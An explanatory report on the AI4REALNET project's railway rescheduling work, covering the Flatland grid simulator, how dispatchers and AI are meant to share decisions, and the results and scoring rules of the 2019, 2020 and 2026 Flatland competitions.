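# AI for train rescheduling in the AI4REALNET project: the railway use cases and the Flatland simulator

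## What problem does the railway work address, and how does Flatland simulate it?

Train rescheduling means changing the times, order, routes or platforms of trains during operations, once events have made the timetable unworkable. Dispatchers do this in operations centres, each responsible for one region of the network. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, studies how AI could take over part of the task or advise dispatchers. The project develops and tests its railway methods in Flatland, an open-source simulator that represents a railway as a grid of track cells.

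Suppose a train breaks down on a busy line with three others behind it, one of them an express. The dispatcher can hold the three at the last station, where they will fill platforms that other trains need, or send them around it on the opposite track, where they will meet oncoming traffic. Letting the express go first may delay a freight train by half an hour. Each choice creates new conflicts further down the line, and since the other trains keep moving, the dispatcher has only minutes to decide.

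*AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), the project's position paper, describes the scale of Swiss and German rail operations. The Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) network has more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals. About 1.32 million passengers a day travelled on the Swiss network in 2023, and SBB plans to raise capacity by 30% by 2040. Deutsche Bahn's network has around 33,000 kilometres of track, and more than 40,000 trains run in Germany every day. The Swiss network is smaller but has denser traffic. *The FLATLAND Framework* (Schneider, 2025) gives it 3,300 kilometres and 11,400 train runs a day, a crude average of 3.5 daily trains per kilometre against 1.2 in Germany. Software such as SBB's Rail Control System supports the dispatchers, but Mussi and colleagues describe the job as still mainly manual and dependent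 on experienced specialists.

### The vehicle rescheduling problem

Planning a railway schedule in advance is a case of the vehicle scheduling problem. Researchers in operations research (OR), the field of mathematical optimisation, search and hand-designed rules for planning, have studied this problem for more than four decades. In 2007 Li, Mirchandani and Borenstein proposed a dynamic version, the vehicle rescheduling problem (VRSP). By their definition, the VRSP "arises when a previously assigned trip is disrupted", and *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) adopts this definition for railways. The task is then to find new schedules and routes for the vehicles while traffic continues.

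On a full modern network the VRSP is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best plan for every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the instance. When two trains need the same stretch of track, one of them must go first, so each such conflict has two possible outcomes. Twenty conflicts allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion, even without alternative routes. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and OR methods often find good plans without proving that no better one exists. Computing time is probably the tighter constraint for a dispatcher, who can't use even an excellent plan if it takes an hour to compute.

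Reinforcement learning (RL) moves most of the computing to an earlier stage. A program learns by trial and error in a simulated environment. At each step *t* it receives an observation of the state *s*, takes an action *a* and collects a reward *R*. Training adjusts its policy, the rule (here usually a neural network) that maps observations to actions, to maximise the expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one complete simulation run of *H* steps:

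E[ R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, a_H) ]

After training, choosing an action takes one quick pass through the network. But the policy comes with no guarantee, and it may do badly in situations unlike those in its training.

A single program that controlled every train on a railway would have to choose actions for all of them at once. With five possible actions per train, ten trains have 5¹⁰ joint actions at every step, almost ten million. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) instead treats each train, together with the program that chooses its actions, as an agent that picks from its own five actions. The agents still affect one another, so each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. It is also hard to work out which train's action raised or lowered a reward that all of them share. Many researchers therefore train the agents with access to shared information and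 let each act alone afterwards.

### The project and the origins of the simulator

AI4REALNET has six use cases across power grids, railways and air traffic, according to *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The EU's Horizon Europe programme and the Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation fund the project, and INESC TEC, a research institute in Porto, coordinates it. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation (AI4REALNET)*, from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, one of the partners, gives a budget of €6.18 million. Work began on 1 October 2023. The partners give different end dates, 31 March 2027 in the University of Kassel's *AI4REALNET* and 31 July 2027 in Politecnico di Milano's *AI4REALNET*.

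SBB and Deutsche Bahn provide the operating problem for the railway strand. The project's industrial partners defined its two railway use cases, one with an AI system that reschedules trains under human supervision and one with an AI assistant that recommends options to a dispatcher. Deutsche Bahn takes part through its infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, formerly DB Netz. The Flatland Association maintains the simulator. The Vienna company enliteAI works on the learning methods, and its Maze-Flatland software underlies the dispatching method described in a later section. ZHAW also works on the railway strand and helps improve Flatland. Adrian Egli of SBB, Irene Sturm of Deutsche Bahn and Manuel Schneider, now of the Flatland Association, co-wrote the 2020 Flatland paper and contributed to the project's position paper.

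Researchers at SBB had built a high-performance simulator with the full physics of train movement, and they wanted to use it to study automated traffic management. Mohanty and colleagues explain that the detail made quick experiments impossible, so they designed Flatland, a much simpler grid world where people could test ideas quickly. It was meant as a first filter before researchers eventually took the good ideas back to the physical simulation.

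AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions online, held the first Flatland challenge with SBB in 2019 and a second at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. AIcrowd staff co-wrote the 2020 paper, and the company hosted the code and documentation. In July 2023, ZHAW announced that it was founding the Flatland Association with SBB and T-Systems (ZHAW, 2023). The association, based in Bern, now publishes the code. Its *Welcome to Flatland* lists SBB, Deutsche Bahn, the French railway SNCF and AIcrowd as partners.

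### How a simulation runs

Each run needs a network, a set of trains and a timetable, which Flatland generates at random within limits the user sets. The standard track generator places "cities", which are clusters of parallel tracks with stations, and joins them with a few lines. The Flatland Association's *Scenario Generation* compares the track generator to an infrastructure manager and the train and timetable generators to a train operator, because separate organisations do these jobs on real railways.

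The network is a rectangular grid of cells, each with room for one train. A train's possible moves depend on its position and on whether it faces north, east, south or west. Each cell has a transition map, a table that lists the permitted exits for each direction of travel. For example, a simple switch may join tracks from the south, north and west. A train that enters from the south can continue north or turn west, while a train from the north or west can only leave to the south. Eight basic cell types, in four rotations, cover the whole network: empty ground, plain track, a crossing, a dead end and four kinds of switch. No cell offers a train more than two exits. Each table takes 16 bits, so the tables for a grid of a million cells fit into 1.9 megabytes.

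Time advances in equal steps, and at every step each agent submits one of five actions. AIcrowd's *Flatland Environment*, the documentation for version 3, defines them as follows:

- Move forward: continue straight on, or start if the train is at a standstill.
- Move left: take the left branch, where the cell has one.
- Move right: take the right branch, where the cell has one.
- Stop.
- Do nothing: a moving train keeps moving and a standing train stays put.

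Trains cannot reverse, except at a dead end, where they turn around. If an agent orders its train into a cell that holds another train, the simulator stops the train instead. The one exception, according to AIcrowd's *State machine*, is that a train may enter a cell that the train ahead vacates in the same step, which lets trains follow one another closely. A train at full speed covers one cell per step, and a train at speed 0.25 needs four steps per cell.

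Every train starts off the map and waits there until its earliest departure time, when it becomes ready. The first movement order after that places it on its starting cell. From then on it is moving, stopped or broken down until it reaches its target. Trains off the map take up no track, so holding a train back before departure relieves a crowded network without blocking other trains. At a real station, a waiting train usually occupies a platform.

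Flatland introduced timetables in version 3. Before that, trains only had to arrive as fast as possible. Now each train has an earliest departure and a latest arrival. AIcrowd's *Timetables* defines delay at any point in a train's journey as the time left until its latest arrival minus the travel time on the shortest path. If a train has 50 steps left and needs 60, the result is −10, a projected delay of ten steps.

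Flatland simulates disruptions as malfunctions, which stop trains at random for a random number of steps. Any train behind a stopped one has to wait or take another route. In AIcrowd's example settings, malfunctions occur at a mean rate of one in 10,000 steps and last between 15 and 50 steps. The program receives the duration as soon as the malfunction begins.

By default, version 3 pays out rewards only when the episode ends, either because all trains have arrived or because time has run out:

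- A train that arrived by its latest arrival time scores 0. A later arrival loses one point per step of delay.
- A train still under way loses its delay so far plus the travel time it would still need on the shortest path.
- A train that never departed counts as cancelled and loses its shortest-path travel time plus a buffer, multiplied by a factor that the user sets.

The 2020 version instead deducted one point per train for each step until that train arrived. The newer rule is closer to what railways mean by punctuality, but it is harder to learn from because a single number at the end reflects hundreds of earlier decisions.

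### What the agents can observe

An agent's observation is the set of numbers its program receives at each step. Flatland comes with three kinds of observation, and users can write their own.

The global observation covers the whole grid. In AIcrowd's *Provided Observations*, it has 23 numbers per cell: 16 for the track layout, five for the state of the trains and two for the targets. A 100-by-100 grid therefore gives each agent 230,000 numbers. These do not show which train is heading for which target, and AIcrowd considers the observation good enough for steering one train but not for coordinating many.

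The local-grid observation limits the view to a window in front of the train and adds a map of distances to the target, since the target often lies outside the window. It gave poor results, and AIcrowd has deprecated it. A rectangular window also suits a railway badly, because a train can never reach much of the ground to its left and right.

The tree observation starts at the train and follows the track in every permitted direction to the next switch, dead end or target. It records what lies on the way as a node, then branches again from there. Each node has 12 entries, including the distance to the target, the number of trains running in the same and in the opposite direction, and how long a broken-down train will stay where it is. Every node has four branches, with placeholders where no track exists, so a tree three levels deep always has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 nodes and about a thousand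 numbers, however large the network is. One entry indicates predicted conflicts with other trains. The standard forecast used for this assumes that every train takes its shortest path, which is least likely to hold when a disruption has forced trains onto detours.

### Two trains on a single track

A small case shows why coordination is difficult. Ten cells of single track, numbered 1 to 10 from west to east, join two double-track sections, with switches at cells 1 and 10. Train A, bound east, is west of the single track and has broken down until step 25. Train B, bound west, can enter cell 10 at step 20. Both trains move one cell per step.

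Either train can go first. If B does, it leaves cell 1 at step 30 and takes the free track on the western side, and A enters the single track after waiting five extra steps. If A goes first, it does not clear cell 10 until step 35, and B is delayed by 15 steps. Sending B first is better, as long as A stays where it is until step 30.

Now suppose A's program sends it off as soon as the repair is complete. At step 25 A enters cell 1, while B is already in cell 5. One step later A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 4. Both then need cell 3, which can hold only one train. If A gets it, each train needs the cell the other occupies. Neither can reverse, and there is no switch between them. This is a deadlock, a state in which trains block one another so that none can move for the rest of the run. Any later train that needs this stretch will get stuck behind them, and the jam can spread to lines unrelated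 to the breakdown.

Every move up to that point was legal, and each train was on its shortest path. The mistake was A's departure at step 25, and by step 26 nothing could repair it. This is why Mohanty and colleagues note that stopping a train deliberately makes sense only right before a switch, where it can still let another train pass.

The rewards reflect the damage only when the episode ends. Suppose A should reach its target by step 60, the target lies 30 steps beyond cell 3, and the episode ends at step 200. If A had waited for B, it would have arrived at step 62 and scored −2. In the deadlock it scores 60 − 200 − 30 = −170. The last term underestimates the delay because it assumes a clear run to the target, which A will never get. The penalty also comes 175 steps after the decision that caused it, and the score doesn't identify that decision.

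### What the grid leaves out

Flatland's designers simplified it deliberately, and some of the omissions make the task easier than a dispatcher's. A train occupies one cell whatever its length. No cell type represents a signal, although SBB has 32,000 of them. In version 3, trains stop instantly and start at full speed. The schedule data contain places, times and speeds, but not passenger connections, crews or onward duties for the rolling stock, all of which can determine which train a dispatcher favours. The Flatland Association calls the generated cities "much simplified" compared with real ones. The simplification that helps an agent most may be that it knows from the start how long a breakdown will last, while a real dispatcher may have only an estimate. For example, if a train is stuck behind a broken-down one and a detour would add 20 steps, it should wait if the breakdown lasts 15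 steps and take the detour if it lasts 50.

Later releases have closed some of the gaps. The Flatland Association's *Environment* describes two additions in version 4.0.5. The first gives trains intermediate stops, each with a time window. A train can still leave a stop early or skip it, but the reward function then deducts a penalty. The simulator enforces only the earliest departure from the starting point. The second addition is over- and underpasses, which represent tracks that cross at different heights. Two trains may share one of these cells if one runs horizontally and the other vertically, an exception to the rule of one train per cell.

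Version 4.0.6 then added variable speed. "Move forward" can now mean accelerate, "stop" can mean brake, and "do nothing" keeps the current speed. Users set the rate of change and can also keep the old behaviour. If the simulator has to force a train to stop at an occupied cell, users can impose a penalty proportional to the train's speed. This gives the agent a reason to slow down in time, as a driver would.

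It is unclear how much of this AI4REALNET contributed. The Flatland Association describes the three features without mentioning the project. The consortium's report for October 2024 to September 2025, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* on CORDIS, lists new scenarios and performance indicators among the project's upgrades to Flatland, but does not name any of the three features.

The new timetables also do not cover everything the project wants to automate. Mussi and colleagues list four ways the supervised system may adapt a schedule: changing the speed of trains, their order, their routes, or the platform at which a train stops. Agents could already change order and route, and version 4.0.6 lets them change speed. But the intermediate stops of version 4.0.5 are fixed places without alternatives, so if an agent moved its train to the neighbouring platform, the simulator would count the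 stop as missed.

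## How are the dispatcher and the AI meant to share the work?

AI4REALNET's two railway use cases differ mainly in who makes the final decision, which is the AI in automated rescheduling and the dispatcher in AI-assisted rescheduling. AI4REALNET's *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures* formally specifies both use cases, and Mussi and colleagues summarise them in the 2024 position paper.

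### The two use cases

The automated system has to use the network efficiently and keep passenger delays low. It can change the speed, order, routes and platforms of trains without asking anyone. A human operator monitors it constantly, adjusts its configuration and identifies when it needs adapting or retraining. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what the operator can adjust: the criteria for giving some trains priority, the delay thresholds, and the algorithms that recalculate the schedule.

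In the assisted version, the AI analyses the state of all trains and tracks in the dispatcher's area and recommends responses when traffic departs from the plan. The 2025 article describes a more equal partnership. Dispatchers can have the AI check their ideas, or check the AI's proposals against priorities and facts it does not have. Both monitor traffic and "both decide on actions", whereas in the 2024 definition the AI only recommends them.

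An invented example illustrates the difference. At 8:00 a local train breaks down on a double-track line, and the AI estimates that it will move again at 8:20. An express will reach the last switch before the broken-down train at 8:06. If it waits there, it loses 14 minutes. If it takes the opposite track, it loses three minutes and delays an oncoming train by five, for a total delay of eight minutes. At 8:02 the driver of the local train phones the operations centre to say that the fault is only a jammed door and the train will leave at 8:10. Waiting would now delay the express by only four minutes.

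Changing the route takes two minutes, so the decision has to be made by 8:04. Mussi and colleagues call this deadline the "last time to decide". They define it for power grids, but it can be calculated the same way for a train approaching a switch.

| Step | Automated rescheduling | AI-assisted rescheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the breakdown (8:00) | The AI detects it. | The AI alerts the dispatcher, who is also watching the traffic. |
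| Proposing a response (8:01) | The AI compares waiting with diverting. | The AI shows the dispatcher both options and their delays. |
| Deciding (by 8:04) | The AI diverts the express at 8:01, before the call. | The dispatcher takes the call and lets the express wait. |
| Intervening | The supervisor can change the settings or return to manual control. | The dispatcher can reject or change any proposal. |
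| Learning from the case | The supervisor notices that the AI overestimates door repairs and has it retrained. | The AI receives the dispatcher's choice as feedback. |

Here the dispatcher saves four minutes by using information from a phone call that the AI didn't have. But if the repair had really taken until 8:20 and the dispatcher had been busy elsewhere and missed the 8:04 deadline, the express would have been delayed by 14 minutes. The automated system would have kept the total delay to eight minutes.

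Mussi and colleagues point out that railway signalling is independent of the rescheduling system, so no rescheduling decision can create a dangerous situation. A bad decision in either mode should therefore only cause delays.

### Levels of automation

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set out the project's general scheme for dividing such work. They split a task into acquiring information, integrating it, selecting a decision and implementing it, and they describe three levels of automation:

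- AI-assisted full human control: the AI gathers and integrates information and may suggest a decision, but only the human acts.
- Joint decision-making: the human and the AI can each observe, decide and act, and each has to know what the other is doing.
- Full AI-based control: the AI carries out simple functions on its own, and the human combines them to complete a task. If something fails, the system falls back to a lower level where the human can control the details.

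The position paper's version of assisted rescheduling fits the first level, and the 2025 version is closer to the second. Automated rescheduling belongs to the third, although a supervisor who adjusts delay thresholds has less to do than one who directs a set of functions.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a power-grid example, not a railway one. They argue that a control room should start at the first level and move up only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. If the same holds for railways, assisted rescheduling would have to come first.

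### Why the advice has to be understandable

Mussi and colleagues base this requirement on experience with earlier decision-support software, where operators needed to understand both the assistance and its limits. A dispatcher with four minutes to decide cannot recalculate the AI's plan, so they have to know when to rely on it. A dispatcher who trusts the AI too little will ignore good advice, and one who trusts it too much will follow bad advice, such as diverting the express when the repair is nearly finished.

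In the 2025 article, Mussi and colleagues argue that simple explanations often fall short, because the user has to trust the explanation as well as the recommendation. They want operators to be able to explore alternatives themselves. In the example, the dispatcher could change the expected repair time and see that the recommendation changes at 8:14, when waiting and diverting both add eight minutes. The dispatcher would then know to ask the driver about the repair time.

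They do not expect dispatchers to understand the underlying algorithm, though managers and regulators may need to know more, for instance after an accident. They also concede that there is little evidence on whether more transparency improves response times, workload or awareness of the situation.

DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, must also avoid discriminating between the train companies that use its tracks. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, conclude that methods based on machine learning therefore seem unfeasible, because it is hard to explain their solutions or prove them optimal. Their own assistant, ADA-PMB, selects measures by mathematical optimisation and uses machine learning only to speed up the search. Their conclusion is awkward for AI4REALNET, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning and has Deutsche Bahn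 as a partner. Even a dispatcher who is satisfied with a learned policy's explanations may not be able to show a freight company that the policy treated it fairly.

If the AI offers only one recommendation, such as "divert the express", the dispatcher can accept it without considering anything else, or reject it and have to find an alternative alone. Leyli-abadi and colleagues prefer evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against several options. They credit it with reducing both blind reliance and unjustified distrust. Their example is GridOptions, a tool in use in a power-grid control room, which gives operators a set of plans with different trade-offs.

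For the broken-down train, such a display might read as follows:

- Divert: eight minutes of delay in total, whatever happens to the repair, but five of them fall on a train that had nothing to do with the breakdown.
- Wait: 14 minutes, all for the express, and the better choice if the repair is finished before 8:14.

After the phone call, the dispatcher would see at once which option to choose. But reading the details takes time, and a dispatcher with a dozen conflicts on the screen may well prefer a plain instruction. Mussi and colleagues mention revealing the details in stages as one remedy, and some exploratory studies support this.

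### Can a supervisor still step in?

The main objection to the automated version is that people are bad at passive supervision. Mussi and colleagues themselves cite human-factors research showing that vigilance drops quickly, fatigue grows, and people lose skills they do not use. If the AI handled 99 of every 100 disruptions, the supervisor would get almost no practice before having to take over the hundredth, probably the hardest, with dozens of trains already out of place. Railways already face this problem to some extent. FHNW, the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland, counts rail traffic control among the jobs in which people mainly monitor and steer automated processes.

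The project aims to give the dispatcher an active role, which Mussi and colleagues call the "director". A director sets goals for one or more AI agents, which work out the details. For example, the director might decide to relieve congestion in one zone by sending trains over secondary routes, and the AI would list which trains to divert and when. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project has also worked on adjustable autonomy, which means varying how much of the work the AI does alone. A railway could let the AI deal with small delays and reserve large disruptions for joint decisions. It could also hand some routine cases back to dispatchers to keep them in practice.

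The dispatcher and the AI are also meant to learn from working together, which is called co-learning. Dispatchers need to know the network, the AI's abilities, the effect of their decisions on colleagues in neighbouring areas, and their own habits. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that the AI could help by letting dispatchers explore, asking them to contribute ideas, and "mirroring", or showing them patterns in their own decisions. A dispatcher might learn that he nearly always lets expresses go first, even when this delays more passengers.

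The AI in turn learns from what dispatchers do. One technique the project studies is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from decisions to the goals behind them. If a dispatcher delays a freight train by five minutes to save an express two, and *w* is the weight of one minute's delay, then

2 · *w*(express) > 5 · *w*(freight)

A minute of the express's time must therefore count more than 2.5 times as much to this dispatcher. Further choices narrow the range. But the method also learns bad habits, and favouring one company's trains would be a serious one because DB InfraGO has a duty of equal treatment.

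This answers the objection better for assisted rescheduling, where the dispatcher makes decisions all day, than for automated rescheduling. There, the dispatcher reviews performance and adjusts thresholds, which looks a lot like the passive role that Mussi and colleagues warn against. They also call it an open question how far human oversight is feasible.

*Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) describes the most concrete railway design so far, which does not use machine learning. Trains negotiate short-term reservations of track, and fixed rules settle conflicts and guarantee that no train waits forever. Dispatchers can inspect the reasons for a decision and change the system's parameters within set limits, and the system records changes for later review. Several of the researchers also work on AI4REALNET,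 though the abstract does not present the method as a project result.

In each of five Flatland scenarios, the baseline ended in deadlock, while the negotiating trains all got through. The baseline was a stress test, so beating it is a modest achievement. In the four hard scenarios, first-come, first-served arbitration got the trains through faster than the more elaborate local ranking, with no loss of robustness. Ließner and colleagues conclude that the reservations and the waiting guarantee account for most of the benefit, but they did not isolate the effect of each part of the control layer. They also tested it without users.

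### The interface and the evaluation plan

Dispatchers would work with the AI through InteractiveAI, an open-source platform for building assistants for operators of critical systems. According to *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025), by the French research institute IRT SystemX, the institute developed the platform with Dassault Aviation, Orange, the grid operator RTE and the railway SNCF, and AI4REALNET is now built on it.

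The prototype has four panels. Mussi and colleagues show them for a power grid, but they carry over to railways fairly easily. The context panel would show the tracks and trains, the timeline panel the sequence of events, the alerts panel the breakdown, and the recommendations panel the options with their expected effects. Operators now have to piece together information from separate screens, and the aim is to replace these with one display organised around their tasks. Mussi and colleagues also imagine later versions that estimate an operator's stress from physiological data and simplify the display when it rises, though dispatchers might reasonably ask who else would see those data.

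The project's evaluation protocol, deliverable D4.1, contains 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for all three domains. It covers technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the balance between human and AI. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two validation campaigns. The protocol's public summaries do not name the railway indicators or give the number of railway scenarios.

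The evaluators will assess workload, trust and user experience while people use InteractiveAI, but the summaries do not specify the questionnaires or scales. To test recovery, programs called perturbation agents simulate failures and cyberattacks, and the evaluators measure how the system recovers. A possible railway measure is the time until total delay returns to its level before the breakdown. An indicator that recorded only the peak would give the same rating to two systems that both let delays climb to 60 minutes, even if one returned to normal after half an hour and the other after two hours.

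CORDIS also mentions indicators for long-term effects on people. These are needed to test the objection about lost skills, because an afternoon on a simulator cannot reveal skills that a dispatcher would lose over two years of supervising.

### Trials with dispatchers

The published material describes plans and tools but reports no measured effect on railway dispatchers. The project's publication list on CORDIS, which runs to 2025, includes a user study of a decision-support tool for power-grid operators but no such study for dispatchers.

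ADA-PMB is the closest example in practice. German dispatchers already use it in six areas, each with between 500 and 2,200 train runs a day. It searches for a plan for up to 60 seconds and passes one on only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible. The dispatcher sees recommendations to change the order, track or line of particular trains, along with the time left to act, and can ignore them.

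Zieger and Richta report both positive and critical feedback, but no figures for how often dispatchers follow the advice or how it affects their workload. They say the advice is hard to act on because it appears in a separate window. The dispatcher has to find the trains in the main control system and then phone the signal setter, who carries out the change. As a result, good advice goes unused, especially when there are many conflicts and dispatchers need help most. DB InfraGO plans to move the recommendations into the main system, where the dispatcher and the signal setter can each accept or reject them on screen and need to phone only if they disagree.

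## What have the Flatland competitions tested, and what did they show?

In the first two Flatland competitions (2019 and 2020), operations research methods clearly beat reinforcement learning. The project's own competition, in 2026, used a task much closer to a dispatcher's, with timetables, intermediate stops and several kinds of disruption. Its winners were due to be announced in July 2026, but searches found no published results.

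### The 2019 and 2020 competitions

The main round in 2019 had 250 test cases with up to 250 trains, which ran at four different speeds. Entrants had to get as many trains as possible to their targets. In *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) infer from the top three teams' presentations that all three planned the trains one after another.

The 2020 edition attracted more than 700 participants and over 2,000 submissions, according to AIcrowd's *neurips 2020 flatland winners*. The task, described in *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021), was to bring all trains to their targets in as few steps as possible on randomly generated maps. There were no timetables, and all trains ran at the same speed. On the worst maps, a train broke down once every 250 steps on average, for 20 to 50 steps. Programs earned a score between 0 and 1 on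 each map and had eight hours to get through as many maps as they could. The first maps had a single train and the last had thousands. The total score therefore depended on computing speed as well as plan quality.

| Team | Track and rank | Score | Trains that arrived | Maps attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | OR, 1st | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | RL, 1st | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 |
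| Netcetera | RL, 2nd | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 |

The best reinforcement learning (RL) entry came eighth overall, 83 points behind the winner, An_Old_Driver. The winner attempted 27 more maps, which can account for at most 27 points of the gap, so at least 56 points came from better results on the maps both teams attempted. Li and colleagues, who include all four members of the winning team, report that their program reached the best RL entry's score after 15 minutes.

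Their method has three main parts:

1. Plan the trains one after another. Each train gets the quickest path that avoids all the trains already planned.
2. Improve the plan. The program picks a few trains, replans their paths, and keeps the new paths if the total travel time falls. It repeats this many times.
3. Keep the agreed order after a malfunction. Trains pass each cell in the order that the plan laid down, even if some have to wait. This rules out deadlocks, but it can cause needless waiting, so the program also replans the trains that were due to use the same switches and crossings after the broken-down train.

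The earlier example of two trains on a single track shows why the replanning helps. If the original plan sends train A through first and A breaks down, keeping that order makes B wait 15 steps. If the program replans and lets B go first, A loses only five steps.

A basic version with one-by-one planning and the fixed order scored 282.6, 68 points more than the best RL entry. The refinements added another 15 points. The largest gain, 5.6 points, came from planning only some of the trains at the start and the rest once traffic was moving, which saved computing time and kept the network from clogging up. Without that gain, the team would have lost to MasterFlatland, another OR team, which scored 296.3.

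JBR_HSE also held trains back. It trained one neural network that all its trains shared, and it let nearby trains exchange learned messages. A train could depart only if a second model estimated that its chance of arriving was above a threshold, which started at 92% and fell over time.

Li and colleagues suggest that RL lost because of deadlocks. An agent that sees only its surroundings can't tell that a train far away will block it, and one deadlock makes the next more likely. Laurent and colleagues also stress this domino effect, and add that OR methods can search the movements of all trains together. Nobody tested this explanation separately, though, and Netcetera's result suggests that it is incomplete. Netcetera's agents were good at avoiding deadlocks, but the program ran out of time after 229 maps, and the team thought it was too cautious on large maps.

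A Flatland 3 Challenge followed, and its settings survive in a standing benchmark, Flatland Association's *Flatland Benchmarks*.

### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition ran from 4 May to 29 June as a "discovery challenge" of ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. It is almost certainly the Flatland competition that Adrian Egli of SBB advertised on 21 May to users of OR-Tools, an optimisation library, as "part of the AI4REALNET project". His post does not name the conference, but it appeared while the competition was running, and its title shares the phrase "dynamic train rescheduling under stochastic perturbations" with the listing in ECML PKDD's *Discovery Challenges*. The project had also planned a Flatland competition for 2026, alongside one for power grids and one for air traffic, according to AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions*.

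Entrants could submit to an OR track or a MARL track. The organisers say they designed the scenarios and scoring to encourage reinforcement learning. But the published rules contain only one scoring formula, so the two tracks' results should be comparable.

All scenarios use one map of 120 by 150 cells with 28 stations, which the organisers divided into five regions. Trains have intermediate stops with time windows. The Flatland Association's *ECML 2026* defines each stop as a set of alternative cells in the same station, so an agent can send its train to another platform without missing the stop. Version 4.0.5 of the simulator did not allow this. The competition therefore covers order, route and platform, three of the four adjustments the project wants to automate. It leaves out the fourth, speed, because trains either run at the top speed of their category or stand still.

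The Flatland Association's *Level Configurations* sets out seven levels of five scenarios each:

| Level | Trains per scenario | Traffic | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 28 | One train per line | None |
| 1 | 36 to 210 | Several trains per line, generous journey times | None |
| 2 | 90 to 532 | More trains, tighter timetables | None |
| 3 | 36 to 210 | Like level 1 | Breakdowns |
| 4 | 90 to 532 | Like level 2 | Breakdowns and departure delays |
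| 5 | 90 to 532 | Like level 2 | The same, but more frequent and longer |
| 6 | 532 | The full map in every scenario | Breakdowns, departure delays and infrastructure failures, which get worse from one scenario to the next |

Departure delays make trains start late, while infrastructure failures affect the track and presumably every train that needs it. Levels 3 and 4 have the same kind of traffic as levels 1 and 2, so a team can compare its scores to estimate how much the disruptions hurt its program's performance.

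Entrants received the map, the list of stations and six of the lines used in the evaluation. They could download example training environments on the same map or generate their own. The organisers hid the other lines, the timetables, the frequency of trains, the malfunction settings and the random seed that determines when malfunctions occur. The seed is the same for every submission, so all programs face the same malfunctions.

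In 2020, by contrast, programs were tested on previously unseen maps. A fixed map is more realistic in one respect, because dispatchers know their region well and only the day's disruptions surprise them. It should also help reinforcement learning. JBR_HSE trained its agents on small maps in 2020 and warned that they might do worse on larger ones, whereas a team in 2026 could train its agents on the test network itself. But a good result on a fixed map is only weak evidence of how the same policy would perform in another region, or in the same region after engineers rebuilt a junction.

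Teams could submit twice a day, or up to 114 times over the 57 days. The hidden scenarios stayed the same, so a team that submitted often might have tuned its program to them without seeing the timetables.

### How the scoring works

Every train starts at zero and loses points for each failure. The Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics* lists these penalties:

- Arriving late at the target costs 1 point per step.
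- Arriving late at an intermediate stop, or leaving it too early, costs 0.5 points per step.
- Skipping an intermediate stop costs 50 points.
- Failing to reach the target costs at least 100 points.
- Never departing costs five times the travel time on the shortest path.
- A collision costs 250 points, scaled by the train's speed.

A collision here means that a train is forced to stop at an occupied cell. In 2020, this only delayed the train. Now the penalty for a train at full speed is the same as for arriving 250 steps late. If the penalty also applies when the train ahead breaks down without warning, agents have a reason to keep their distance.

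The penalties also determine when skipping a stop gives a better score. If waiting for a free platform would make a train reach its target 60 steps late, the train scores better by passing through the station, which loses only 50 points, though its passengers might prefer the delay.

To make scenarios of different sizes comparable, the organisers convert the penalties into a score between 0 and 1. If *T* is the maximum length of the episode in steps, *N* the number of trains and *Rᵢ* the total reward of train *i*, then

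score = 1 + [ max(*R*₁, −*T*) + … + max(*R_N*, −*T*) ] / (*T* · *N*)

No train can therefore lose more than *T* points. Take an episode of 200 steps with four trains. One is on time and scores 0. Another arrives ten steps late and scores −10. The third skips a stop but is otherwise punctual, for −50. The last never departs. Its journey would have taken 40 steps, so it loses 5 × 40 = 200 points. The score is

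1 + (0 − 10 − 50 − 200) / (200 × 4) = 1 − 0.325 = 0.675

If the cancelled journey had been 60 steps long, the penalty would have been 300 points, but the cap would have left the score at 0.675. A train that has already lost *T* points can't lower the score further, so a program can let it wait indefinitely to clear the way for others.

Four trains that each arrived 65 steps late would also score 0.675. A dispatcher would consider that very different from one cancelled train and three that ran roughly as planned.

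The final score is the sum over all 35 scenarios, each worth up to one point however many trains it has. A single train is therefore worth up to 0.125 points in the smallest scenario, which has eight trains, but less than 0.002 on the full map. Levels 0 to 2 contain no disruptions, yet they account for 15 of the 35 possible points, so a program that planned timetables perfectly but rescheduled poorly could still get a respectable total.

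### The stopping rule and the computing limits

The evaluation stops after any level in which, on average, fewer than 25% of the trains reach their targets. Suppose a program gets 60%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5% of the trains to their targets in the five scenarios of level 2. The average is 24%, so the program keeps its points for level 2 but is not tested on level 3. This rule is harsh on a program that copes badly with dense traffic, because level 3 has far fewer trains than level 2 and the program might have handled the breakdowns there quite well.

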